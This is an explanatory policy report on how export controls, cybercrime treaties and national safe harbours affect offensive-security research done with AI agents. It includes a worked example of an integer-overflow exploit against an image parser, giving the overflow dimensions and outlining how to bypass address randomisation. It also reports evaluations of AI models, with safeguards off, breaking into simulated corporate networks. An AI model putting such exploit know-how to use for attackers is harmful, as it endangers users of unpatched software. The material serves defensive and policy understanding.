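# International rules for offensive-security AI research and how they can leave room for defence

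## What offensive-security research with AI is and how rules reach it

Offensive-security research means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems to study them. Academics, hobbyists and government agencies do it, as do consultants whom companies pay to break into their networks. Since about 2023, researchers have also built AI agents for this work, using language models that can run commands and use the results to select the next step. Much of this research protects people because researchers can get flaws fixed before attackers exploit them. The same findings and software would also help attackers, which makes the field dual-use. Governments have tried to regulate it with instruments ranging from arms-export lists to criminal codes. Software and the people who test it are spread across many countries, so one government's rule soon affects defenders elsewhere. International rules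 therefore have to restrain attackers without stopping people who look for flaws to fix them.

### One flaw, from crash to patch

A hypothetical but ordinary case starts with a programmer who maintains a free library for opening image files. Thousands of other programs, including browsers and e-mail clients, use the library. Its parser reads the bytes of a file and turns them into a picture. A defender gives an AI agent the parser's source code and asks it to look for flaws.

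The agent notices a mistake in how the parser reserves memory. The parser reads the image's width and height from the file, multiplies them and reserves one byte per pixel. It stores the product as a 32-bit number, which has a maximum of 4,294,967,295 and starts again from zero beyond that. An image declared as 65,536 pixels wide and 65,537 high needs 4,295,032,832 bytes, but the stored number wraps round to 65,536. The parser therefore reserves room for only one row of pixels and writes the second row into memory that belongs to something else. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The maintainer now knows where to look, as would an attacker who read the same description.

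Agents can be wrong about code, so the defender wants confirmation. The agent makes a small file with those dimensions, opens it in a test copy of the library and records the crash. Security people call this kind of minimal exploit a proof of concept. It shows the maintainer that the vulnerability is real, and it will later serve as a test. An attacker can also use the file to crash programs that open it, or as a starting point for a more harmful attack.

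That something worse is a full exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. Whoever makes the file chooses the bytes in the second row. If the neighbouring memory holds the address of code that the program will run next, the right bytes can divert the program to instructions the attacker has chosen. Modern operating systems place code at random addresses to make this difficult, so the agent may need another flaw that leaks an address, and a lot of trial and error. Many crashes can't be exploited, so a working exploit shows the defender how serious the flaw is. An attacker could also use the exploit as it stands, so it is the part of the agent's output that a criminal would pay for.

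Finally, the agent proposes a patch, which in this case is a few lines that check the multiplication before the parser reserves any memory. It reopens the file that caused the crash, sees no crash, and checks that ordinary images still load. The defender sends all of this to the maintainer. This step is called vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it and later perhaps to the public. Researchers have long disagreed about the timing. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) recounts that one camp wants to publish openly so that vendors have to act, while vendors and emergency response teams prefer a private report, time for a patch, and publication afterwards.

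Even the patch helps attackers, because anyone can compare the old version of the library with the new one, see the added check and work out what it prevents. Every machine remains open to attack until it is updated, and intruders rely on that delay. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) describes the annual review of the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to which state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a patch.

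### Why defenders attack

The oldest reason for offensive-security research is penetration testing. An automated scan only lists possible weaknesses, whereas a penetration tester, as Happe and colleagues define the term, explores a system to find and exploit a real one. This shows the client which of the listed weaknesses an intruder could actually use. Red teaming is broader, with testers playing an adversary against a whole organisation, including its staff and alarms. The US cybersecurity agency CISA ran two such engagements with very different results and drew general lessons from them (Geller 2026, *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results*).

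Patches also need to be tested by attack, since the surest way to check one is to try the exploit again. A bad patch can do as much damage as an intruder. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, gives the example of a patch that takes down the VPN that staff use to reach the company network (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Testers have recently begun to evaluate AI models by having them carry out attacks, which is the only direct way to learn what a model could do for a criminal. Some people argue that defenders must also train their own offensive agents. The British government already uses advanced models to look for weaknesses in its own networks. One project, DROMOS, began as a four-week pilot, moved into live government systems and found hundreds of possible security issues, some critical.

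Governments worry that attackers can also use the vulnerabilities AI finds. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* says that AI that finds vulnerabilities efficiently benefits software developers, but that malicious actors can then exploit those vulnerabilities faster and on a larger scale. The agency's example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, according to its US developer Anthropic, can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into working exploits.

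Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents loosen several limits on conventional offensive tools at once. A tool such as Metasploit, a widely used collection of ready-made exploits, can do only a known list of things to a target that a person has picked, and operating it takes some skill. Agents' actions can't be fully predicted, their effects are open-ended, and far more people can run them. Earlier tools loosened only one limit at a time. Happe and colleagues also compare agents unfavourably with biology, because a laboratory is expensive to set up and another copy of a model costs next to nothing. They conclude from costs and incentives, rather than from measurement, that the technology favours attackers in the short term, though they can point to JadePuffer, which in July 2026 became the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out from start to finish.

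### What the models could do by December 2026

According to the same source, models in common use had limited hacking ability in 2023, but by 2025 research prototypes could match junior penetration testers. The clearest public measurement since then comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had completed its hardest range.

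AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a range that imitates a firm doing sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, with encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weak path for the model to find. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that each model started from a machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. It was given only the objective of recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research network. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4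 hours and cost $168.

The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the result shows what they could do for their developer, a customer with a less restricted version or a thief who had stolen them, not for an ordinary subscriber. No human or AI security team was watching, whereas on a real network somebody would have had fifteen hours to notice the intrusion. One of Windows' stronger password protections was off for technical reasons, and an error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal services without breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. However, most real organisations have older and messier networks than Zero Energy, and AISI expected that a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' performance. Tests on real products still show limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular,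 reports that the model solved 39% of the firm's "Hard" challenges and none of its "Elite" ones.

The NCSC's own assessments that autumn appear to conflict. In September Chismon argued that attack suits automation better than defence does, because an agent can tell whether an exploit has worked. Defence often has no such signal, and its mistakes happen on live systems. Defenders, he wrote, "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can". In its annual review in November, the NCSC said that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the systems and can change them. The two positions are compatible if defenders have yet to use their advantage, and the NCSC did say that doing so would take investment and direction. It also judged it highly likely that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by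 2028.

By 24 November the NCSC was reporting "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers combined agent software designed for red teaming with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses they exploited. A ban on research into unknown vulnerabilities would therefore have done little to stop these attacks, though prompt patching would have helped a lot. In Zero Energy, by contrast, the models devised new techniques themselves, so keeping such models from attackers would make a difference.

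### Where a rule can act

In the parser case, a rule could apply to any of five things. It could cover knowledge, meaning the sentence about the wrapped number and any write-up of it. It could cover tools, meaning the exploit and the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and a procedure to follow). It could also cover the model itself, the people who may use it, or what those people do, such as opening the crafted file on a test machine or mailing it to a stranger.

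Attackers and defenders differ most plainly in their acts, because the defender has permission. But a rule on acts usually takes effect only after the harm is done, and only if the police can reach the culprit. A rule on knowledge takes effect earlier, but it also withholds information that software maintainers need. Rules on models depend on somebody being able to enforce them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a customer, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. Its later tests showed a narrower gap, but they predate the jump that came with Mythos Preview. Happe and colleagues point out that building human approval into the tools helps honest operators avoid accidents but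 does not stop criminals, who can approve the actions themselves.

Governments and companies work on these points with a handful of instruments.

| Instrument | What it does | Where it would touch the parser case |
|---|---|---|
| Export control | Requires a government licence before an item, software or technical knowledge goes abroad or to a foreign national; one international list names "intrusion software" | Sending the exploit, or the means of making it, to a maintainer in another country |
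| Criminal law | Punishes entry into a system without permission and, in some countries, making or supplying the tools | Running the exploit on someone else's machine, perhaps writing it at all |
| Reporting duty | Obliges a finder or vendor to tell a named body about a vulnerability, usually by a deadline | The report to the maintainer, and who else receives a copy |
| Access condition | Restricts a capable model to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked | Whether the defender may use the agent |
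| Limit on publication | Keeps details back, by government order or by the researchers' own choice | The write-up and the crashing file |

### Five questions to put to any rule

Suppose the person running the agent works in São Paulo, the model runs on servers in Virginia and the maintainer lives in Prague. Fixing the flaw may then depend on three governments and at least one company. The answers to five questions show how a rule would treat this case.

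1. What is controlled? A rule on exploits and a rule on software that helps to write exploits sound alike, but the broader wording could take in the agent, the model and much of the testing equipment that the industry uses every day.

2. Who is exempt, and how do they prove it? Some laws offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that meets stated conditions. A security company can show contracts and call its lawyers. A student who found the flaw at a weekend may have nothing to show except an e-mail to the maintainer.

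3. Who decides, and how fast? After the Zero Energy result the NCSC wanted organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A defender who waits six weeks for a licence has in practice received a refusal.

4. Does the exemption hold across borders? The researcher in São Paulo could satisfy every condition at home and still need permission from Washington to use the model, or find that Czech law treats the crashing file differently.

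5. What happened to defensive work? Drafters may fully intend to spare defenders and fail. The evidence lies in late patches, withdrawn conference talks and products that vendors stopped shipping abroad, and it is always incomplete, because a flaw that nobody dared to look for leaves no trace until an attacker finds it.

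## The Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence. In 2013 its members added equipment, software and know-how for breaking into computers to their common list. They meant to restrict companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but security researchers feared that the wording would restrict their own work instead. After four years of argument, the members added an exemption for people who report and fix flaws. The exemption is narrower than defenders might assume, and the rules are a poor fit for AI agents that write exploits.

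### A list that each state applies for itself

The Arrangement dates from 1996 and takes its name from a Dutch town. It replaced CoCom, a Cold War committee of seventeen states that kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. Its membership is now much more mixed, and includes Russia, Ukraine, the United States, India and almost all of the EU, but not China, Brazil or Israel. Members decide by consensus at a plenary that normally meets once a year, usually in December, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a guide from NTI, a US non-profit that works on weapons threats.

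A listing has no legal force of its own. Each government must write it into national law and then decides which licences to grant. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, call this discretion and point out that members, unlike CoCom's, have no formal review or veto over one another's sales. Pyetranker (2015), in *An Umbrella in a Hurricane*, lists two related weaknesses, the lack of binding enforcement and the lack of a rule against undercutting, which means selling a customer what another member has just refused to sell. Pyetranker expected the 2013 controls to fail for these reasons and because software is so easy to move.

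EU member states have less freedom. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025), an annex to the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, makes the Wassenaar controls part of EU law that binds every member state directly.

### Why Britain and France wanted the controls

Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, traces the 2013 entries to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Human rights organisations sued a French company for supplying the Libyan government with equipment that activists linked to torture. In Britain, Privacy International and other campaign groups pressed ministers to restrict programs that such governments could use to intercept e-mail, instant messages and webcam data. British and French negotiators then secured two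 new entries on the Wassenaar list, one for intrusion software and one for systems that search the traffic of a whole national or regional network for information about individuals. The second entry drew far fewer objections.

The human-rights case for a licence rests on the risk that the buyer is a government that will spy on its critics. A dissident whose phone the secret police have infected cannot usefully complain to the police. Often only the exporting country has both the power to stop the sale and some reason to do so, and without a licence requirement its officials might not learn that a sale was planned.

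### What the list covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) defines intrusion software as a program that meets two criteria. First, it must be specially designed or modified to evade a device's "monitoring tools", such as antivirus products and firewalls, or to defeat its "protective countermeasures", such as sandboxes and the random placement of code in memory. Second, it must extract data, alter data on the device, or make another program leave its normal path and run instructions from outside. The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost equipment.

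In the parser case from the previous section, the file that merely crashes the image library is probably not intrusion software, because it defeats no protection and runs no outside instructions. The full exploit is intrusion software, because it defeats the random placement of code and makes the parser run the attacker's instructions. A penetration tester's exploit would meet the definition as well as a criminal's, since the definition doesn't depend on whether the machine's owner has consented.

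In 2013 the members required licences for equipment and software specially designed for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software, but not for intrusion software itself. Experts involved in the negotiations told the legal forum Just Security that the target was commercial spyware such as FinFisher, whose seller marketed it to secret police, and that they had not meant to restrict the exploits and malware that researchers legitimately use. Controlling the surrounding software made some sense for that purpose, because spyware companies also sell the console their customers need to build the infection, send it to a phone and collect the results.

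An article in Just Security questioned whether anyone could separate intrusion software from the software that installs it. An auditor's rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) needs an installer, which may be a single line of code. If the control covers only that line, it does little to stop spyware. If the installer counts as part of the rootkit, the distinction disappears.

Another entry, which caused more trouble, required a licence to export "technology", meaning technical knowledge, for developing intrusion software. A researcher could therefore send a finished exploit abroad without a licence but might need one to explain how it worked.

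General notes at the front of the list exempt anything in the public domain, as well as basic scientific research, which the list limits to work without a specific practical aim. Most exploit research has such an aim, so it falls outside the research exemption. Governments can also read such exemptions narrowly, as the Netherlands did when it required an export licence for flu research, a case described in a later section. The public-domain exemption has the odd effect that a researcher may need a licence to send instructions for an exploit privately to one colleague abroad, but needs none to post the exploit and full instructions where anyone, including criminals, can read them.

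### The American draft and the objections

On 20 May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these controls, published a draft rule for comment. According to Hinck, BIS said that commercial penetration-testing products would need licences, and that any exploit might need one if it went abroad or reached a foreign national. The draft also removed exemptions for software on general sale and offered none for security research.

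The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received almost 300 comments, which its *Information Security Controls* (2021) groups into three main objections. Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and technically inaccurate. Many also saw a heavy licensing burden on legitimate business, and many warned that the control on technology "could cripple legitimate cybersecurity research". The security companies Symantec and FireEye supported the first objection by explaining that the definition could cover ordinary protective products, which also hook into a running system and change its code.

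These were mostly forecasts, and some came from firms with products to sell. But the controls did visible harm in at least one case abroad. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from sponsoring a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because of the legal difficulty of handling the winning exploits under Japan's version of the controls.

The Commerce Department withdrew the draft. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker wrote that the United States would try to get the intrusion-software controls removed at that year's meetings. That December the American negotiators could not persuade the other 40 members even to narrow the wording. Lawmakers from both parties then urged the new administration to try again in 2017.

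Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security, and Iain Mulholland joined the US delegation at the technical meetings in June 2016 as outside experts on reporting flaws and responding to attacks. In The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, Moussouris argues that the 2013 text could have delayed the response to the WannaCry worm, which spread around the world in 2017, by days or weeks while defenders waited for licences. People who dismantle a botnet, a network of hijacked machines, exchange its control software and their analysis of it while the attack is still going on. Under the 2013 wording, each message they sent across a border might have been a controlled export.

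Moussouris also writes that every member except the United States had already put the 2013 controls into national law. If her reading of the text was right, defenders in dozens of countries had been working under that threat for some time, yet she gives no example of a response that a licence delayed. Perhaps officials did not enforce the rule against defenders, or defenders did not know about it, and so the work continued even though, on her reading, it was unlawful without a licence.

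### What changed in December 2017

The members made three changes. First, they replaced "operation" of intrusion software and "communication with" it with "command and control", which better describes someone directing an infection than an analyst's program exchanging data with a captured sample. Second, they exempted software that only delivers updates, provided that the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises them and that the updated software is not itself a hacking tool. The third change, which mattered most for defensive research, exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on technology. A companion note preserves each government's right to check that exporters are complying.

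Vulnerability disclosure means "identifying, reporting, or communicating a vulnerability to, or analyzing a vulnerability with" people or organisations "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", and the purpose must be to resolve the vulnerability. Cyber incident response means "exchanging necessary information on a cybersecurity incident" with people or organisations with the same responsibility, in order to address the incident.

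The exemption depends on who receives the information. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs*, a guide to the later American rule, gives examples of recipients who qualify, including software developers, system administrators, emergency response teams and the organisers of bug bounties (schemes that pay people for reporting flaws). A fellow researcher who is only interested in the flaw does not qualify. If the student in the previous section wanted a second opinion from a professor abroad before telling the maintainer, the exemption would not obviously cover the message. The student could safely tell the professor which product had the flaw, because BIS treats such facts as outside the control, but privately sending instructions for turning the flaw into a working exploit would be risky.

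The 2017 exemption also covers only technology. The entry on software for generating, commanding or delivering intrusion software has the note on updates but no exemption for disclosure or incident response. In the same document, the munitions list entry on software for military offensive cyber operations does exempt both, as long as they serve non-military defence.

### How the United States filled the gap

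BIS published its final version as an interim rule in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022. The rule copies the 2017 text and adds a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters who meet its terms ship without applying for a licence. ACE covers the hardware and software that Wassenaar's own exemption leaves out.

ACE's terms depend on the destination and the customer. For intrusion-related items, it allows exports to most countries without further conditions on the recipient and excludes embargoed countries. Intermediate rules apply to the countries, including China, that American export law puts in Group D for various security reasons. Government bodies in these countries, and people acting for them, generally cannot receive items under ACE, with limited allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Private recipients in the more sensitive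 parts of the group qualify if the export serves vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if they belong to a favoured category such as banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies.

BIS also made ACE depend on the system owner's permission. Whatever the destination, an exporter may not use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without the owner's authorisation.

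Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a law firm's guide, ranks these provisions among the most complicated in American export law. In one of BIS's examples, a security professional trains the defenders of a partner company in a Group D country, and licence exception ACE covers the session. The partner then invites a few local officials, who may bring technical consultants. The trainer now needs a licence, because the officials and their consultants might receive controlled material. A freelance trainer may not have the staff that a large company has to notice this problem.

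BIS expected little effect on legitimate work. But it had no export data for the new intrusion-software entries, and estimated the number of licences from general trade in telecommunications and computer services. It estimated that one application would take 29.6 minutes, which covers submitting the form but not waiting for an answer.

### One proof of concept under three texts

Suppose an American researcher has found the parser flaw and writes to the maintainer in Prague. This time the proof of concept gets past the random placement of code in memory and opens the calculator, rather than only crashing the library. Opening the calculator is a customary way to show that an attacker could have run any program. The researcher attaches an unpublished explanation of how to build the exploit. The message also includes the custom program that generates and delivers the exploit, so that the maintainer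 can test a patch against many variants.

| What the researcher sends | Wassenaar text of 2013 | Wassenaar text of 2017 | US rule of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proof of concept | Probably no licence | No licence | No licence |
| The explanation | Licence needed | No licence, because the maintainer will fix the flaw | No licence, for the same reason |
| The program that generates and delivers it | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence, thanks to ACE |

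There has been disagreement about whether the controls cover proofs of concept. A proof of concept is intrusion software, which the list does not control, but Hinck thought that the 2013 control on technology would have covered proofs of concept too. BIS has since settled the point for American exporters. It says that a researcher who privately sends an exploit to a foreign vendor needs no authorisation for the exploit or the vulnerability report, and needs none for the accompanying know-how if the vendor will use it to resolve the flaw.

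If the library belonged to a private company in Shenzhen, the answers would be the same, but sending the generator would then depend on ACE's provision for disclosure. If the recipient were a Chinese government agency, the researcher could still send the explanation but would need a licence for the generator. If the maintainer in Prague wanted to pass the generator on to a tester in São Paulo, ACE alone would not be enough. The Czech maintainer exports under EU law, whose control list follows Wassenaar's, and would need an authorisation under that law.

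### Models and agents that write exploits

The members wrote these entries years before language models could break into computer systems, so whether the controls reach an AI agent depends on wording chosen for other products. An agent that reads the parser's source code and points to the faulty multiplication resembles a vulnerability scanner. BIS places scanners outside the control because they find flaws without exploiting them. If the agent also writes an exploit that defeats a protection and runs outside code, it generates intrusion software in any ordinary sense. Whether the control covers the agent then depends on whether somebody "specially designed or modified" it to do so.

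The entry probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model, because its developer also built it for tasks such as writing letters and debugging spreadsheets, and its skill at exploitation came with its skill at programming. A model that a company has trained further on exploits is more likely to be covered, since "modified" describes that training quite well. People could still argue over whether a file of model parameters counts as software, technology or neither. That doubt doesn't apply to the harness, the much smaller program around the model, because it is ordinary software. A harness built to turn crashes into exploits fits the entry closely. A security firm might therefore be free to export the general model but need a licence for the harness, even though the model supplies most of the skill.

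Two common ways of distributing models escape the control. A developer who releases an open-weight model without restrictions on passing it on has put it in the public domain, which exempts it. A developer who keeps the model on domestic servers and sells access may not be exporting it. BIS concluded that a consultant who runs penetration-testing software from a server in the United States for an overseas client is not exporting the software. The regulations do not cover services either. By the same logic, a foreign customer who sends requests to a model in Virginia receives only its answers. If an answer contained a finished exploit, it would need no licence, although detailed instructions for writing one might, unless the customer was responsible for fixing the vulnerability. US export controls can still reach hosted models, as the directive that shut off two Anthropic models in June 2026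 showed.

The intrusion-software entries thus do not cover the channels through which most people, including criminals, get capable models. They apply most clearly to specialised tools that one company sends privately to another, as much of the security industry does. An exemption for software would matter more now than in 2017, because an AI-assisted report may well include an agent that reproduces the attack and tests the patch. Under the 2017 text, the vendor can receive the agent's written findings without a licence, but sending the agent itself may require one.

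### Whether spyware sellers felt the controls

The controls gave officials some power over the companies that Britain and France had in mind. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a spyware company in Milan, which then had to seek permission for each sale outside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged former managers from the FinFisher group with selling surveillance software outside the EU without the required licence. But the power took effect late in both cases. Hacking Team had held a general licence until 2016, and the FinFisher charges came years after the sales.

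The trade did not stop either, and Hinck records continuing revelations after 2013 that European companies had sold surveillance toolkits to Middle Eastern dictators. In response, the European Commission (2016) proposed stricter rules, partly to prevent human rights abuses through surveillance and intrusion systems. The Dual-Use Regulation that followed in 2021 lets authorities require a licence even for unlisted surveillance products if the buyer may use them for internal repression. Because this approach is based on a particular customer's expected use, it poses less risk to a researcher who sends an exploit to a vendor, but it works only if someone finds out about the customer in time.

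Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but its law adopts the controls automatically. In early 2016 it tried to define intrusion software more rigorously, and a few months later it substantially reduced its licence requirements. Licensing restrains sellers only if officials are willing to refuse licences, and Ruohonen and Kimppa note that national discretion allows economic policy to influence enforcement. Police and intelligence agencies in the exporting countries may also be customers of the same firms. The evidence suggests that the controls inconvenienced some spyware sellers and stopped few. Their benefit, which must be weighed against the burden on defenders, is therefore smaller than the drafters hoped, though nobody can count the sales that companies never attempted.

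### Adding AI to a list that needs everyone's consent

The current edition of the list dates from the December 2025 plenary, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. The chair's statement on that year reports that members continued a "comprehensive and systematic review" of the dual-use and munitions lists. This review is routine and does not in itself indicate a plan to list AI models. Listing them would require the agreement of both Russia and the United States, and that agreement has become hard to get even for much less contentious technology.

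In 2022 and 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, members proposed various additions. Russia objected, and only minor and editorial changes passed. Several states then introduced their own controls. Spain controlled certain quantum computers, the Netherlands controlled equipment for making advanced chips, and from 2024 Britain, Canada and others adopted similar measures. The EU followed in November 2025. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, the EU's annual update included, for the first time, emerging technologies on which the multilateral groups had not agreed, and listed them in a separate "500" series.

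A control on exploit-writing models could spread in the same way, from one national list to the next. Governments could move much faster than they did between 2013 and 2017, but each would also write its own exemption for defenders, and a researcher who relied on the American one would have to check the rules again in the Czech Republic. The common list changes only by consensus, which gives the existing exemption some protection because no single government can remove it, but also means that no single government can extend it to software on that list.

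## Cybercrime treaties and national protections for security researchers

Export controls apply when a researcher sends something abroad or to a foreign national, but criminal law also covers what researchers do on their own machines and on other people's. Two treaties set out which acts their members must treat as computer crimes. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention dates from 2001 and had 82 parties by June 2026, while the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime is not yet in force. Both exempt people who make or keep hacking tools for authorised testing, but not people who enter a system without permission to find and report a flaw. A few countries protect such people under their own law, but that protection does not bind foreign courts, and none of these countries has written rules for AI agents.

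### When a hacking tool is a crime

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention requires members to punish the "misuse of devices". Article 11 of the UN convention, printed in the Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025), repeats it with small changes. The offence covers producing, selling, importing, distributing or possessing a device, including a program, that is "designed or adapted primarily" for one of the core computer crimes (illegal access, illegal interception, and interference with data or with a system). It also covers passwords and other credentials, whatever they were designed for. The accused must have acted intentionally and "without right", meaning without the owner's consent or any other legal justification. They must also have intended that someone would use the item to commit one of the core crimes.

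The Budapest negotiators disagreed about tools with both criminal and legitimate uses. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), which is not a binding interpretation, they considered covering only devices made exclusively for crime but decided that prosecutors could hardly ever prove this. They also rejected covering every device that a criminal could use. They chose to cover devices made "primarily" for crime, expecting this to usually exclude dual-use products. The requirement of criminal intent also protected companies that sell tools to counter attacks.

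Another clause, almost identical in the two treaties, rules out liability when the purpose is not criminal, "such as for the authorized testing or protection" of a system. Strictly, the clause adds little, because the offence already requires criminal intent. But a defence lawyer can show a judge a plain sentence, and "such as" leaves room for other harmless purposes.

In the parser case, a defender who writes a full exploit for the maintainer commits no offence under either text. The developer of a harness that turns crashes into exploits also commits no offence, even if a criminal later downloads it, provided the developer did not intend that. By contrast, the Wassenaar definition of intrusion software does not depend on purpose.

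National laws can be harsher than the treaties. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, supplying a tool is a crime if the supplier believes someone is likely to use it for an offence. A prosecutor could argue that many people who publish a working exploit for a popular program believe this. Germany's equivalent law alarmed developers before it took effect in 2007, and the lead developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, gave up the project. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a program's suitability for crime was not enough, and that its maker must have had a criminal purpose. The ruling removed much of the legal risk for developers, though some had already stopped their work.

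### Entering a system without permission

The testing clause applies only to tools. Article 7 of the UN convention requires states to punish intentional access to a computer system without right, even if the intruder does no damage and means well. A state may choose to limit the offence to people who get past a security measure, or who intend to obtain data or have some other dishonest aim. The Budapest Convention gives states much the same choice.

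Azerbaijan chose the narrower offence, declaring that it would punish access only when someone breaches security measures either to obtain data or with dishonest or criminal intent. This helps a researcher who logs in, confirms the flaw and leaves, but it may not help one who copies a customer record as proof, because that researcher intended to obtain data.

Interference with a system is a separate offence. An article in CyberScoop warned that simulated attacks could count as hindering a system without authorisation, and that countries might copy the offence into their laws without protecting testers. The fear seems exaggerated for commissioned red teaming, because the client's consent gives testers a right to act. It is more realistic for uninvited research and for tests that spill over onto a supplier's machines.

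Article 53 of the UN convention lists steps that states may take to prevent cybercrime, including "recognizing the contributions of the legitimate activities of security researchers". This applies only to researchers whose sole aim is to make service providers and their customers on the state's territory safer, and who meet the conditions set by domestic law. States need not take this step, and recognition does not give researchers immunity. The wording also fits the parser case poorly, because a programmer in Prague who maintains a free software library hardly meets the convention's definition of a service provider as someone who enables users to communicate or who handles data for such a service.

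Security researchers had asked for much more. In February 2024, more than a hundred of them signed a statement asking the negotiators to protect good-faith work explicitly and make malicious intent part of the offences. Rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, also objected to the convention's investigative powers. Article 28 requires states to let their authorities order anyone who knows how a system works, or how its owner protects it, to provide "as is reasonable" the information needed for a search. Such an order could require a researcher to reveal an unpatched flaw, which police might then prefer to use rather than have fixed.

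The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which supported the negotiations, replied that the convention protects human rights and promotes legitimate research. The text requires states to apply it consistently with human rights law and to use investigative powers proportionately. It also leaves legal defences to each country, so any member may adopt a safe harbour for researchers. Supporters can add that the Budapest Convention has had a similar access offence for two decades without mass prosecutions of researchers. However, the critics' main complaint still holds. A government that wants to jail an inconvenient researcher can apply the offences and omit the defences without breaching the articles on computer crime, so only its human rights obligations would restrict it.

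### Where the UN convention stands

Russia first proposed the UN Cybercrime Convention, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024. Seventy-two countries signed it at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. Tennant calls this level of support unexpectedly high, although few technology companies attended the ceremony. Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, put the number of signatories at 96 on 4 December 2026. They include Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States.

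Only three states have ratified the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Qatar ratified in February 2026, and Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. The convention enters into force on the ninetieth day after the fortieth ratification, and a ratification by the EU would not count in addition to those of its members. States can sign until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia intends to ratify with reservations.

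At a UN meeting in January 2027, governments will discuss whether to negotiate a supplementary protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention, which Propp sees as another opening for Russia to pursue its aim of controlling information. A protocol could in principle protect researchers, but they may struggle to be heard. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that member states failed in January 2026 to agree on how outside groups may take part in the conference that will oversee the convention. Those terms were still in dispute in November.

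### What five countries offer

Real protection therefore has to come from national law, and the conditions differ a good deal.

| Country | Who qualifies | What they must report, and when | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Anyone who acts without intent to defraud or harm | A short notice to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre within 24 hours of discovery, and a full report within 72 | Courts and prosecutors | In force |
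| Portugal | Anyone who seeks no gain beyond normal professional pay | An immediate report to the owner, the national cybersecurity centre and whoever controls any personal data involved | Courts and prosecutors | In force since April 2026 |
| Germany | Anyone who means to report the flaw to somebody able to get it fixed | No fixed deadline | Courts and prosecutors, if enacted | Draft of November 2024, which lapsed |
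| United Kingdom | In the proposal reported in May 2026, accredited British nationals | Not announced | Courts and prosecutors, if enacted | Promised |
| United States | Anyone doing good-faith security research | No fixed deadline | Federal prosecutors only | Policy issued in May 2022 |

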